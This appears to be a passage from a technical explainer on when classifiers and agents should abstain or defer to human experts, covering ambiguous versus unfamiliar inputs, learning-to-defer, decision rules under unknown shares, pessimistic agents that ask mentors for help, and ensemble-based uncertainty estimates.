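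An artificial example in the 2023 paper shows why a supervisor needs both scores. The familiar inputs have three possible labels, and the unfamiliar inputs are clustered where the classifier is fairly sure of one of them. A supervisor that used only *r*(*x*) could not meet the 70% and 20% targets. One that used only *g*(*x*) met them but misclassified 15.7% of the familiar inputs it accepted. Combining the two scores reduced this to 13.3%.

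With real images, developers have to estimate *r*(*x*) and *g*(*x*). Franc, Prusa and Paplham's "double-score" method adds a score that is good at detecting likely errors to one that is good at detecting unfamiliar inputs. In one test, the familiar images came from CIFAR-10 and the unfamiliar ones from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different categories. When the supervisor accepted 80% of the familiar images, the error rate among them was 0.68% with the softmax output alone, 0.67% with the distance to the nearest training examples alone, and 0.65% with both. The combined score also matched the distance score at telling familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

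These gains are small, and the combinations did not always outperform the single scores. When the familiar images were handwritten digits and the unfamiliar ones were pictures of clothes, one of the single scores ranked a familiar image above an unfamiliar one 98.5% of the time, compared with 96.2% and 97.6% for the two combinations. This does not contradict the theorem, which applies to the exact values of *r*(*x*) and *g*(*x*). Developers rarely know *g*(*x*) or π for inputs they have not yet seen.

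The cost *e*₂ also has to apply to every unfamiliar input, including a car at night that the classifier might label correctly. Hendrickx and colleagues describe a sleep-stage classifier that was wrong about a third of the time on children, so *e*₂ would be about 0.33 there rather than 1. If abstaining on a child is as inconvenient as abstaining on an adult, *e*₃ is 0.2. With the other figures as before, a recording 20 times as typical of children as of adults adds about 0.14 to the total instead of 1.05, so the supervisor should still use the answer if *r*(*x*) is below 0.06.

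### Balanced and missing evidence

Philosophers who study suspended judgement also distinguish two kinds of reason for giving no answer. A *positive* reason supports suspending judgement, while a *privative* reason is the lack of a good enough reason for any answer. Someone who knows that a lottery is fair has a positive reason to suspend judgement about which ticket will win. Someone who has hardly any evidence about a question, or whose evidence is evenly balanced, has only a privative reason.

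Schuster applies this distinction to classifiers. If some features of a picture suggest a husky and others a retriever, the system has evidence for both labels but none for abstaining as such, so Schuster counts abstention on ambiguous inputs as privative. But if a picture is unlike all the training data, that is itself a reason to abstain, and the system can discover it before considering any labels. Schuster therefore counts abstention on unfamiliar inputs as positive.

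One could also argue the opposite. The blurred photograph with 500 cats and 500 dogs among its near copies is much like the fair lottery, because a good record shows that the chances are equal. For an unfamiliar input, the classifier has hardly any relevant evidence, which is a standard example of a privative reason. Which description fits seems to depend on whether we consider the evidence about the label or about the input.

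The difference between balanced and missing evidence is more useful to a supervisor. It is close to Keynes's distinction between the probability of a conclusion and the weight of the evidence for it. If the evidence is balanced, another thousand labels of the same kind will probably leave the chance of a cat near 50%, but if evidence is missing, a few labels may resolve the doubt.

Schuster also points out that a separate supervisor answers a different question from the classifier. The classifier identifies the breed of dog in a picture, and the supervisor checks whether that answer is certain enough. People who suspend judgement are responding to the original question, so Schuster thinks a classifier that has learned "abstain" as one of its own outputs is closer to what they do. With either design, someone still has to decide what to do when the system abstains.

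### Choosing between several actions

A supervisor that does not use the classifier's answer often has several other options, but not all of them suit both kinds of input.

| Action | If the input is ambiguous | If the input is unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Report the label probabilities | Useful if the probabilities are accurate | Misleading, because few relevant data support them |
| Get another view | Useful if it shows what the first one left out | Useful if the first view was faulty, but a second may be just as unfamiliar |
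| Ask an expert | Useful if the expert has more information | Often useful, because the expert may have seen such cases |
| Refuse and raise an alarm | Withholds probabilities that someone could have used | Suitable if the input is invalid or nobody is available to help |
| Collect the input for training | Little use once the label probabilities are well measured | May help with similar inputs later |

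This is why the imagined ultrasound system reports a probability when a scan is unclear but calls a doctor when a scan shows an implant. Suppose the system can only report probabilities or ask an expert. Suppose also that half of its doubtful inputs are ambiguous and half are unfamiliar, with the following costs.

| Action | Cost if ambiguous | Cost if unfamiliar | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
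| Always report probabilities | 1 | 10 | 5.5 |
| Always ask an expert | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Choose the cheaper action for each input | 1 | 3 | 2 |

If the system can't tell the two kinds of input apart, it should always ask an expert, at an average cost of 3.5. Telling them apart perfectly would reduce the average cost to 2, so a diagnosis is worth up to 1.5 per doubtful input. If the expert cost less than 1 on ambiguous inputs, asking the expert would be the cheaper action for both kinds, and a diagnosis would be worth nothing.

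Real supervisors sort inputs imperfectly, so suppose the supervisor recognises each kind correctly with probability *a*. An ambiguous input then gives a loss of 1 with probability *a* and 4 otherwise, which averages 4 − 3*a*. An unfamiliar input gives a loss of 3 with probability *a* and 10 otherwise, which averages 10 − 7*a*. The average of the two is 7 − 5*a*, which is below 3.5 only if *a* is above 0.7. A supervisor that sorted correctly 60% of the time would raise the average loss from 3.5 to 4.

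The 70% figure assumes that the supervisor is equally good at recognising both kinds. Mistaking an unfamiliar input for an ambiguous one adds 7 to the cost, while the opposite mistake adds only 3. A cautious supervisor that recognised 95% of unfamiliar inputs but only 40% of ambiguous ones would be right 67.5% of the time, yet would reduce the average cost to about 3.1.

How common each kind is also matters. If 90% of the doubtful inputs were ambiguous, always reporting probabilities would give an average loss of 1.9, and perfect sorting would give 1.2. The supervisor would then have to sort with about 79% accuracy to reduce the loss at all, and could reduce it by at most 0.7.

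Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*, built a supervisor of this kind for software that recognises emotions in photographs of faces. Ten people had labelled each face, so the researchers could measure how ambiguous it was. They trained five networks, treating disagreement between them as a sign that an image was unfamiliar and the networks' average uncertainty as a sign of ambiguity. If the networks disagreed too much, the supervisor rejected the image or passed it to a person. If they agreed but were uncertain, it reported the ambiguity.

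The researchers tested this on a mixture of ordinary photographs and others they had blurred or otherwise damaged. When the supervisor rejected 70% of the damaged images, it kept 18.0% of the ambiguous ordinary faces, while a supervisor that used a single network's confidence kept 9.8%. Inoshita and Ueno describe this as a roughly 1.8-fold improvement, but rejecting 70% of all images at random would have kept 30% of the ambiguous faces. With both scores, ambiguous faces apparently tended to rank as more suspicious than damaged ones. With the illustrative costs above, recognising 18% of ambiguous inputs and 70% of unfamiliar ones would give an average cost of about 4.3, so sending everything to the expert would have a lower average cost.

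Inoshita and Ueno also found that ordinary confidence is enough when the only goal is to avoid errors by abstaining. Averaged over coverage levels, the error rate was 7.3% with a single network's confidence and 8.6% with the disagreement-based score. In this comparison, they did not report results for a weighted sum of the two scores, which Franc, Prusa and Paplham recommend based on their theorem.

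### Does the expert know any better?

Chow's rule gives abstention a fixed cost and ignores what happens to the input afterwards. *Learning to defer* is a set of methods that take the expert's performance into account. Developers train a deferral rule on inputs for which they know both the correct label and what the expert answered. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, give the best rule for a classifier that is already trained. The system should defer when

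(expected loss of the classifier) − (expected loss of the expert) ≥ *c*

where *c* is the cost of consulting the expert. If the expert never makes mistakes, the second term is zero and the condition is essentially Chow's rule.

Suppose each mistake carries a penalty of 1 and consulting the expert carries a penalty of 0.1. The classifier has a 40% chance of error on the ambiguous squiggle. An expert who sees only the same squiggle also has at least a 40% chance of error, so deferring adds at least 0.1 to the expected penalty. On a scan with an implant, the classifier might have a 45% chance of error and the expert 5%. Deferring would then lower the expected penalty from 0.45 to 0.15, so the system should defer. Chow's rule with an abstention penalty of 0.1 would abstain on both inputs, because the classifier's chance of error exceeds 10% on each.

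An input that is ambiguous for the classifier may be clear to an expert who has more information. A postal worker can read the rest of the address, and a doctor can look up a patient's history or examine the patient. An expert can also do better with the same information if the classifier uses it badly.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction for AI agents that carry out multi-step tasks. It separates the chance that an agent will fail from the "intervention advantage", which is how much intervening would improve the outcome. For example, an agent may be very likely to fail at a task that nobody could help it complete.

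*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) proves that a system with several experts available should defer only if at least one expert is more likely to be right than the classifier, and should then choose the expert most likely to be right. This result assumes that all mistakes are equally bad and that consulting an expert carries no penalty.

*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) proposes choosing the expert by the labels still in doubt. If the classifier has narrowed an input down to 4 or 9, the system should look at how often each expert tells 4s from 9s and ignore their results on other digits. An expert who is right 85% of the time overall but 95% on 4s and 9s would be a better choice than one who is right 90% of the time on every digit. This seems sensible, but most 4s and 9s are easy to read, so a good record on them is weak evidence that an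 expert can read a squiggle halfway between the two.

Unfamiliar inputs pose a similar difficulty. Learning to defer relies on records of how experts performed on past inputs, so it has the least data on inputs unlike those, where an expert might help most. Soen and colleagues also cite earlier work in which simple confidence thresholds failed when the inputs changed or the experts were specialists.

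People cannot always help with a classifier's difficult inputs. The experienced dermatologists in the study by Cino and colleagues did badly on the skin images that all the networks had misclassified. But networks and people do not always have difficulty with the same images. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) compared eight trained networks with labels from many people, using photographs of faces and the CIFAR-10H images. The correlation between a network's uncertainty and human disagreement was only 0.24 to 0.55, on a scale where 1 means that the two rank the images identically. Many images probably leave a network uncertain even though people agree on the label, and those are good candidates for deferral.

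Researchers do not agree on which kind of input people should review. Inoshita and Ueno send unfamiliar faces to a person and report the probabilities for ambiguous ones. In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*, Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues (2026) classify texts such as restaurant reviews. They would send ambiguous texts to a person and use unclear results on unambiguous texts as a reason to collect training data. When both kinds of uncertainty are high, their system declines to answer.

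Their results make this choice look odd if the goal is to avoid errors. They report 85.7% for the ambiguous reviews on which the classifier was not otherwise uncertain, and 56.6% for clear reviews on which it was uncertain. If these are accuracy rates, as their discussion suggests, a reviewer could correct far more mistakes among the clear reviews. But Mukherjee and colleagues involve a person for a different reason. One of their ambiguous reviews is the single word "Disappointing", and reasonable people might disagree about how severe a complaint that is. Human review makes sense there if the reviewer has the authority to decide what the label should be, even if that person is no more likely than the classifier to match the recorded one.

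### Which inputs are worth collecting?

Adding an input to the training data doesn't help the person waiting for an answer, so it is worthwhile only if it helps the classifier with later inputs. Ambiguous inputs are worth collecting until their probabilities are well measured. In the cat and dog example, one more label helps when there are only two labels, but makes almost no difference when there are 1,000.

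Labelling an unfamiliar input can be much more useful, but only if similar ones will turn up again. In Young's toy case, labelling one type B input settles the label of all the others. Without that label, the classifier has a 50% chance of being wrong about each one. If 100 of the next 10,000 inputs are of type B, labelling one in advance prevents 50 errors on average. If only one is, it prevents half an error on average, which may not be worth an expert's time. Photographs taken with the lens cap on might be common, but developers will not learn much from labelling more of them.

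Developers can also learn from an unfamiliar input what else to collect. Schuster imagines a system that recognises dog breeds and rejects a picture of a dog in the snow. If all its training pictures were taken in summer, the remedy is to gather pictures from every season rather than to add that one. However, developers who collect only the inputs a supervisor rejects will miss the unfamiliar ones it accepts, so they also need to check some of the accepted inputs.

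Mukherjee and colleagues likewise recommend collecting clear inputs that confuse the classifier, such as a review that praises the food and complains about the service. Another of their experiments seems to support the opposite priority. Their classifiers predict intermediate concepts, such as whether the service was good, before predicting an overall label. On SST-2, a standard collection of texts labelled by sentiment, they replaced five of these concept predictions with the recorded values. Accuracy rose by 19.1 percentage points when they replaced the most ambiguous concepts, but by only 2.1 points for those with the highest epistemic uncertainty. They conclude that people with a limited budget for annotation should correct ambiguous concepts first.

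This result needs some caution because a language model supplied the concept labels for SST-2, and there was no record of human disagreement to show which concepts were really ambiguous. The restaurant reviews had such a record, and the gains there were 18.7 and 6.4 points. But that dataset has only four concepts, so it is unclear how replacing the top five could produce two different results. Correcting a concept is more like taking a second photograph than adding a training example, because it supplies missing information about one review. That can help a great deal with that review without teaching the classifier anything about the next one.

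## What should a supervisor do when unfamiliar inputs have no known probability?

The best rule that Franc and colleagues found requires the share of inputs that are unfamiliar, π, and the ratio *g*(*x*), which compares how often unfamiliar and familiar inputs look like *x*. Developers cannot measure π before the system is in use, and it may change later, for instance when a hospital buys a new scanner.

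The decision can depend heavily on these numbers. Take an input that is twice as typical of unfamiliar inputs as of familiar ones, so *g* is 2, and suppose the classifier has a 0.02 chance of error if the input is familiar. As before, abstaining on a familiar input costs 0.2, answering on an unfamiliar one costs 1, and abstaining on an unfamiliar one costs nothing. The supervisor should use the answer if

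0.02 + 2 · π/(1 − π) < 0.2

This holds when π is below about 8.3%. So for the same input, the supervisor should answer if 5% of inputs are unfamiliar and abstain if 10% are. The decision depends just as much on *g*. If 5% of inputs are unfamiliar, the supervisor should answer only if *g* is below about 3.4, and developers can estimate *g* only by guessing what unfamiliar inputs will look like.

### Three rules for an unknown share

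Suppose the developers are confident that the share is between 1% and 15% but have no basis for saying more. This is Ellsberg ambiguity. For a given share π, the chance that this input is unfamiliar is 2π/(1 + π), which gives the following expected losses.

| Option | Loss if share is 1% | Loss if share is 15% | Worst loss | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 0.039 | 0.276 | 0.276 | 0.128 |
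| Abstain | 0.196 | 0.148 | 0.196 | 0.157 |

The worst-case rule, which is maxmin expected utility applied to losses, picks the option with the smaller worst loss. Here it recommends abstaining.

*Minimax regret* leads to a different choice. An option's regret is its loss minus the loss of the best option for the same share. If the share is 15%, answering has a loss of 0.276 and abstaining has a loss of 0.148, so answering has a regret of 0.128. If the share is 1%, abstaining has a regret of 0.157. The rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smaller, which here is answering.

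*Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) prefers minimax regret to the worst-case rule when nobody can offer a credible prior, because maximum regret measures how much worse decisions become when the true state is unknown. That seems a good reason here, since the worst-case rule compares the loss from answering when the share is 15% with the loss from abstaining when it is 1%, and the share cannot be both. A flaw of minimax regret is that adding a third option can reverse the choice between the first two.

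A supervisor could also choose at random whether to abstain. Abstaining on 45% of inputs like this one would reduce its maximum regret to 0.070, though a hospital might struggle to explain such a policy to patients.

Another approach considers every possible share but penalises implausible ones. Hansen and Sargent develop rules of this type in *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*. Suppose the developers' best guess is 5%, and the penalty is λ times the relative entropy between a share and that guess. With λ = 1, the penalised worst loss is 0.209 for answering and 0.184 for abstaining, so the supervisor should abstain. With λ = 10, the figures are 0.121 and 0.181, so it should answer. The better choice changes from abstaining to answering at a λ of about 1.3.

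Planning for a range of possible shares of unfamiliar inputs protects a supervisor against a wrong guess about how common those inputs are, but not about what they look like.

### Does the worst case reject everything?

If the share could be anything up to 100%, the loss from answering could be 1 on any input, while the loss from abstaining could never exceed 0.2. The worst-case rule would then reject every input, even the clearest handwritten 7. Minimax regret would do the same, since the greatest regret would be 1 for answering and at most 0.2 for abstaining. Limiting the share does not help if *g* can be arbitrarily large, because the unfamiliar inputs might all look like that 7.

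A supervisor can use evidence to narrow the range of possible probabilities. *Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing Under Contaminated Likelihoods* (2014) deals with data in which an unknown proportion of examples belongs to the wrong group. It works out which proportions are feasible given the data and minimises the worst-case risk over those alone. In its example, some current employees will soon resign, but records more than a year old show who stayed. A hospital could similarly count the unfamiliar scans from last year. That count would be a poor guide to next year if the hospital began to treat a different group of patients.

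Developers can also cap the rejection rate. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* includes a model that sets a minimum coverage instead of a penalty for abstaining. The version by Franc and colleagues does not depend on the share of inputs that are unfamiliar, but the mix of inputs it accepts does. If the supervisor exactly meets its targets of accepting 70% of familiar inputs and 20% of unfamiliar ones, unfamiliar inputs make up 1.5% of accepted inputs when their share is 5%, and 22% when it is 50%. Developers also need examples of unfamiliar inputs to check the 20% target.

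Another reply is to count reviewers' time, which the example left out by assigning no loss to abstaining on an unfamiliar input. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) derives break-even points for deferral that include the loss from each review and the reviewer's error rate. Suppose each review adds a loss of 0.15 and the reviewer is wrong 5% of the time, with a loss of 1 for each mistake. Deferring then has an expected loss of 0.2 on every input, familiar or not, and the share at which the supervisor should stop answering rises from 8.3% to 10.1%.

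Reviewers can also run out of time. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) compares deferral methods by whether they account for reviewers' limited capacity and whether they have a fallback, an action that developers fix in advance for inputs outside the range of the training data. It warns that a fallback does not make a system robust to change in general. A fallback also doesn't help with unfamiliar inputs that the system fails to detect.

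### Guarantees for arbitrary inputs

The worst-case rule is less extreme when applied to many inputs together. Suppose a factory knows that at most one of its parts is faulty. All its training examples are sound, and 1,000 new parts arrive for inspection. Any one of them might be the faulty part, so a supervisor that considers each part separately abstains on all 1,000, for an average loss of 0.2. But since at most one part is faulty, answering "sound" every time causes at most one error, for an average loss of at most 0.001.

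Kalai and Kanade (2021) built a method on this idea in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*. It takes labelled training examples and a batch of new, unlabelled inputs. It treats every classifier that belongs to a chosen family and fits the training examples as a possible true labelling rule, and it chooses where to abstain to minimise the worst-case average loss over the batch.

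They proved that the expected loss is at most

α · D + 2*d* · log₂(3*n*)/*n*

Here α is the penalty for abstaining, and *n* is the number of training examples and the size of the batch. D measures how far the new inputs' distribution is from the training distribution, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they do not overlap. The complexity of the family is its *VC dimension*, *d*, the size of the largest set of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible way. If α is 0.2, D is 0.1, *d* is 10 and *n* is 10,000, the bound is 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.05. The method does not require D or the share of unfamiliar inputs, and Kalai and Kanade point out that it performs essentially as well as if both distributions were known.

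*Learning Against Nature* (2026) considers statistical inference against an imaginary opponent who picks the worst data source. If the opponent can pick a new source for each possible result, more data does not reduce the maximum regret. If the decision-maker commits to a rule before seeing the data, the opponent has to pick one source for all results, and the sample size matters.

An earlier method by Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, limits errors and needless rejections separately. It trains a classifier, then looks for other classifiers that agree with it on the training examples but disagree on many of the new inputs. It rejects the inputs on which they disagree and repeats the search. Looking at the whole batch also helps against an attacker who submits thousands of copies of one input that the classifier gets wrong, because the cluster is suspicious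 even though each copy may look normal. Goldwasser and colleagues trained a variant of the method on handwritten lower-case letters and tested it on a mixture of lower and upper case. It was highly accurate on the letters it accepted, and most of those it rejected were capitals.

These guarantees are consistent with the theorems of Fang and colleagues, which show that detecting unfamiliar inputs cannot in general be learned from familiar examples alone. The methods also use the new inputs before making decisions, and they only have to avoid errors, not identify what is unfamiliar. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) extends such guarantees to systems that imitate an expert's actions. It explains that a guarantee covering arbitrary changes in the inputs requires either abstention or assumptions about the structure of the problem.

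The methods still make strong assumptions. The new inputs must be available in a batch, and the correct labelling rule must stay the same. The main results for classification also assume that one classifier in the family labels every input correctly, so no input is ambiguous. Goldwasser and colleagues studied the case in which even the best classifier in the family is wrong on a share η of inputs. No method can then guarantee a rate of errors and rejections below the order of √η. If η is 1%, that is roughly 10%, so a little ambiguity can weaken the guarantee considerably.

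Inputs often arrive one at a time, and the system has to respond to each immediately. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) studies a stream in which some inputs come from a fixed but unknown distribution and an adversary injects any number of others. The learner is penalized for every wrong answer and for abstaining on an input from the distribution, but not for abstaining on an injected one. The paper gives an algorithm whose wrong answers and penalized abstentions shrink to a negligible share of the inputs as the stream grows, provided that the adversary chooses the injected inputs in advance.

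They also proved that a learner cannot keep both errors and needless abstentions very low. With a million inputs, an adversary can force any learner to make at least 31 errors or 500 needless abstentions on average, even for some very simple families of classifiers.

*Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) gives the best possible trade-off between errors and needless abstentions in this setting, up to constant factors. A learner can keep each at around √(*dT*), which is about 3,200 for a million inputs (*T*) and a VC dimension (*d*) of 10. If the learner knows the distribution of normal inputs, it makes at most 480 errors and, on average, at most two needless abstentions, even though it knows nothing about the unfamiliar inputs.

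Not penalizing abstention on injected inputs makes sense in Blanchard and colleagues' example, where a processor guesses which branch of a program will run and starts work on it early. If the processor abstains, it waits, as an ordinary processor would anyway. Waiving the penalty makes less sense in a hospital, where an attacker could flood reviewers with strange scans.

These results also assume that every label is certain. Heinzler (2025), in *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings*, allows noisy labels for one simple family of classifiers, those that split a line at a single point. A noisy label may be wrong, so the learner needs more evidence before it can rule out the classifiers that disagree with that label, whereas a single label is enough when there is no noise.

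### Agents that ask for help

An agent that takes many actions in a row may meet something unfamiliar at any step. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a pessimistic agent that starts with a large collection of models of the world and updates their probabilities from experience. At each step, it takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 95%, and finds the plan with the highest expected reward under the least favourable of them. If even that plan has a worst-case expected reward of zero, the agent defers to a mentor, who may be a human. It may also defer when the mentor seems likely to do much better.

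Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of deferring falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one toy case, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between actions worth 1 and 0.5, and the agent ends up choosing the better action more than half the time.

Their main safety result is that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the one to cause an event that has not happened before. The reason is that the true model of the world can be altered so that all rewards drop to zero forever once the event happens. The two models make identical predictions until then, so no experience before the event can be evidence against the altered one. If β is high enough, the agent keeps considering the altered model, and any plan that causes the event is worth nothing in the worst case.

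The chance that this protection fails is at most (1 − β)/(*c* · *w*), where *w* is the initial probability of the true model and *c* is the altered model's probability relative to the true model's. If *w* is 1% and *c* is 0.1%, β must be 99.99999% to keep this bound at 1%. Cohen and Hutter suggest that a period under the mentor's control could raise *w* before the agent takes over.

The proof assumes that the true model is in the collection, that actual rewards stay above some positive minimum, and that the agent's models can represent the event. The event may therefore be an unknown unknown to the designers, but the agent is not unaware of it. The result also applies to good events, so a very pessimistic agent would leave it to its mentor to try a new cure. Cohen and Hutter did not provide a practical algorithm, since the calculations are feasible only for very simple collections of models.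 They also did not show how long the agent will need its mentor.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study agents that can ask a mentor for help and whose mistakes may be irreparable. Small risks add up, so an agent that is 99.99% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 steps without a catastrophe. They show that, in general, any algorithm either asks the mentor constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour belongs to a family that an algorithm could learn in the ordinary setting, where no mistake is catastrophic, the agent can ask less and less often and still be nearly as safe as the mentor.

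*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes a simple version of this policy. The agent acts if its situation is close to one in which the mentor has already helped, and otherwise asks for help. Developers have to choose a measure of closeness under which the mentor's advice for one situation also applies to nearby ones. This is much like having to know the minimum gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

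Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) take a more optimistic approach in *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*. Their agent starts with an incomplete list of its possible states. When it reaches a new state, it adds that state to the list and assumes that its value is the average of the known states' values. They proved that the agent's average loss per attempt, relative to the best policy, shrinks towards zero as the number of attempts grows.

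The proof relies on a "homeland condition", under which undiscovered states have, with high probability, no more value than the average known state. The average is therefore a generous estimate, which encourages the agent to explore and learn the true value. The agent also returns to its starting point after every attempt, so no mistake is permanent. These assumptions might suit a video game, but in a hospital the same approach would mean treating a strange scan as no harder than an average one, so the supervisor would usually accept the classifier's answer.

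### Would a broad prior do as well?

A Bayesian would put a prior on the unknown share. For a single decision, only the average share under that prior matters, and the supervisor should answer if that average is below the same 8.3% threshold. If every share from 1% to 15% is equally likely, the average is 8%, just below the threshold, so the supervisor should answer.

The table shows how each rule treats the example input if the lowest possible share is 1% and the developers gradually raise the highest.

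| Rule | Abstain if the highest possible share is above |
|---|---|
| Worst case | 9.9% |
| Bayesian, every share equally likely | 15.5% |
| Minimax regret | 16.6% |
| Bayesian, every doubling equally likely | 28.7% |

Under the last prior, a share between 1% and 2% is as likely as one between 2% and 4%. Both priors are natural ways to express ignorance, but their results differ more from each other than the first prior's result differs from that of minimax regret. *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* similarly argues that there is no consensus on a default prior and that the choice affects decisions. A Bayesian could reply that the other two rules are just as sensitive to the highest possible share, which the developers also have to choose.

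The approaches are also closely related mathematically. *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (2022) characterises a minimax rule as the Bayesian rule for the "least favourable" prior. In the example with shares from 1% to 15%, that prior puts a 48% chance on a share of 1% and a 52% chance on 15%. The average share is 8.3%, so a Bayesian with this prior is indifferent between answering and abstaining, and the random policy described earlier is one of the best available.

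*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) compares infra-Bayesian and classical agents in experiments. An infra-Bayesian agent uses ordinary probabilities where it has grounds for them and sets of possibilities where it does not, a condition the paper calls Knightian uncertainty. The agent then picks the policy with the best worst-case outcome.

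Its method of updating also deals with the objection that a maxmin player may abandon a good plan. The agent still counts what it would have earned from outcomes that an observation has ruled out. In the earlier example, the player wins $100 if the ball from Ellsberg's urn is yellow and must otherwise bet on red or black. After learning that the ball is not yellow, the player still counts the winnings from yellow. The plan to bet on black is therefore worth $66.67 under every mixture, while the plan to bet on red might be worth only $33.33, so the player sticks to black.

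In one experiment, the infra-Bayesian agent repeatedly chose between two slot machines. The first paid out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. These probabilities could change at every step, so past results did not help predict later ones. The agent always chose the second machine, which guaranteed an average reward of at least 0.4. It did better in the worst case than Bayesian agents that were certain of one extreme pair of probabilities. But Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also choose the second machine.

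Another experiment included a trap. One arm gave a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%, but in "risky" worlds the better arm occasionally gave a penalty of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world.

| Worlds that were risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expected 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
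| 99% | Bayesian, expected 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expected 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did much better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with an accurate prior. In mostly safe worlds, its caution hurt its performance.

These experiments did not include a Bayesian with a broad prior, but their results imply that an agent loses 9.6 on average for each pull of the better arm in a risky world, and 0.4 for each pull of the worse arm in a safe one. A Bayesian who knows which arm is which should therefore avoid the better one if it puts the chance of a risky world above 4%. With even odds on the two kinds of world, it would be about as cautious as the infra-Bayesian agent and would lose about as much in safe worlds.

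## What signals could tell ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones?

A supervisor that reports probabilities for ambiguous inputs and calls an expert for unfamiliar ones has to measure the two kinds of uncertainty separately. It cannot do this from the softmax output of one network, so researchers have tried comparing several networks, measuring an input's distance from the training examples, and letting the classifier return a set of answers instead of a single one.

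### Comparing several networks

An *ensemble* is a group of networks, usually five to ten, trained on the same examples from different random starting points. They should give similar answers on inputs like those examples, but they may differ on other inputs, where the examples did not constrain their answers.

Researchers turn this into numbers with entropy, which measures how evenly a set of probabilities is spread:

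H = −Σ *p* · log₂ *p*

With two labels, H is 0 bits if one label has a probability of 100% and 1 bit if each has 50%. To get the total uncertainty, we average the networks' probabilities and calculate the entropy of the result. To get the aleatoric part, we calculate each network's entropy first and then average. The difference is the *mutual information*, which researchers use as the epistemic part:

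total entropy = average entropy of the members + mutual information

*Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains the middle term. If we knew which network was right, we would have no epistemic uncertainty, and that network's entropy would measure the aleatoric uncertainty. Since we don't know, we average the networks' entropies.

Suppose two networks sort pictures into cats and dogs.

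| Input | Network 1 | Network 2 | Total entropy | Average entropy of members | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred animal | 50% cat | 50% cat | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fox | 100% cat | 100% dog | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sofa | 99% cat | 99% cat | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

The blurred animal and the fox have the same total entropy, but splitting that entropy separates them completely. The method does not flag the sofa, however. It assumes that networks disagree about unfamiliar inputs, and ordinary training does nothing to ensure this. Two networks of the same design, trained on the same pictures, may both have learned to treat a soft brown texture as a sign of a cat.

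Shared errors can also make unfamiliarity look like ambiguity. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, show that unaccounted-for bias makes the aleatoric estimate too high and the epistemic estimate too low. For example, if every network can draw only straight boundaries between classes and the true boundary is curved, they may all give 50% to an input that has one clear label. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) argues that a model's spread can still be trustworthy locally if it is properly calibrated, but that even a calibrated spread cannot include bias.

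The split also shows why a single network is unreliable. The fox and the blurred animal have the same total entropy, but the ensemble members' average entropy is lower for the fox, so at least one member must be more confident about the fox than about the blurred animal. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) proved a general version of this result in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*. Developers who train only one network cannot tell whether theirs is one that is more confident about the fox.

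### Conflict and ignorance

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, object that mutual information measures conflict more than ignorance. Someone who knows nothing about the share of cats might treat every share from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. The formula gives this person 0.72 bits of aleatoric uncertainty and only 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty. The two networks that disagree about the fox get the maximum of 1 bit of epistemic uncertainty. Yet someone who knows that the share is either 0% or 100% knows more than someone who knows nothing about it.

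The same calculation applies to the earlier example of one blurred photograph with three possible sets of records.

| Labels on similar pictures | Total | Aleatoric estimate | Epistemic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 cats, 500 dogs | 1 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 1 cat, 1 dog | 1 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| none | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |

The epistemic estimates are in the right order, but most of the uncertainty counts as aleatoric even when there are no records. In that case, the aleatoric estimate of 0.72 bits reflects only the starting assumption. The true value could be anything from 0 bits, if all such pictures show cats, to 1 bit, if half of them do.

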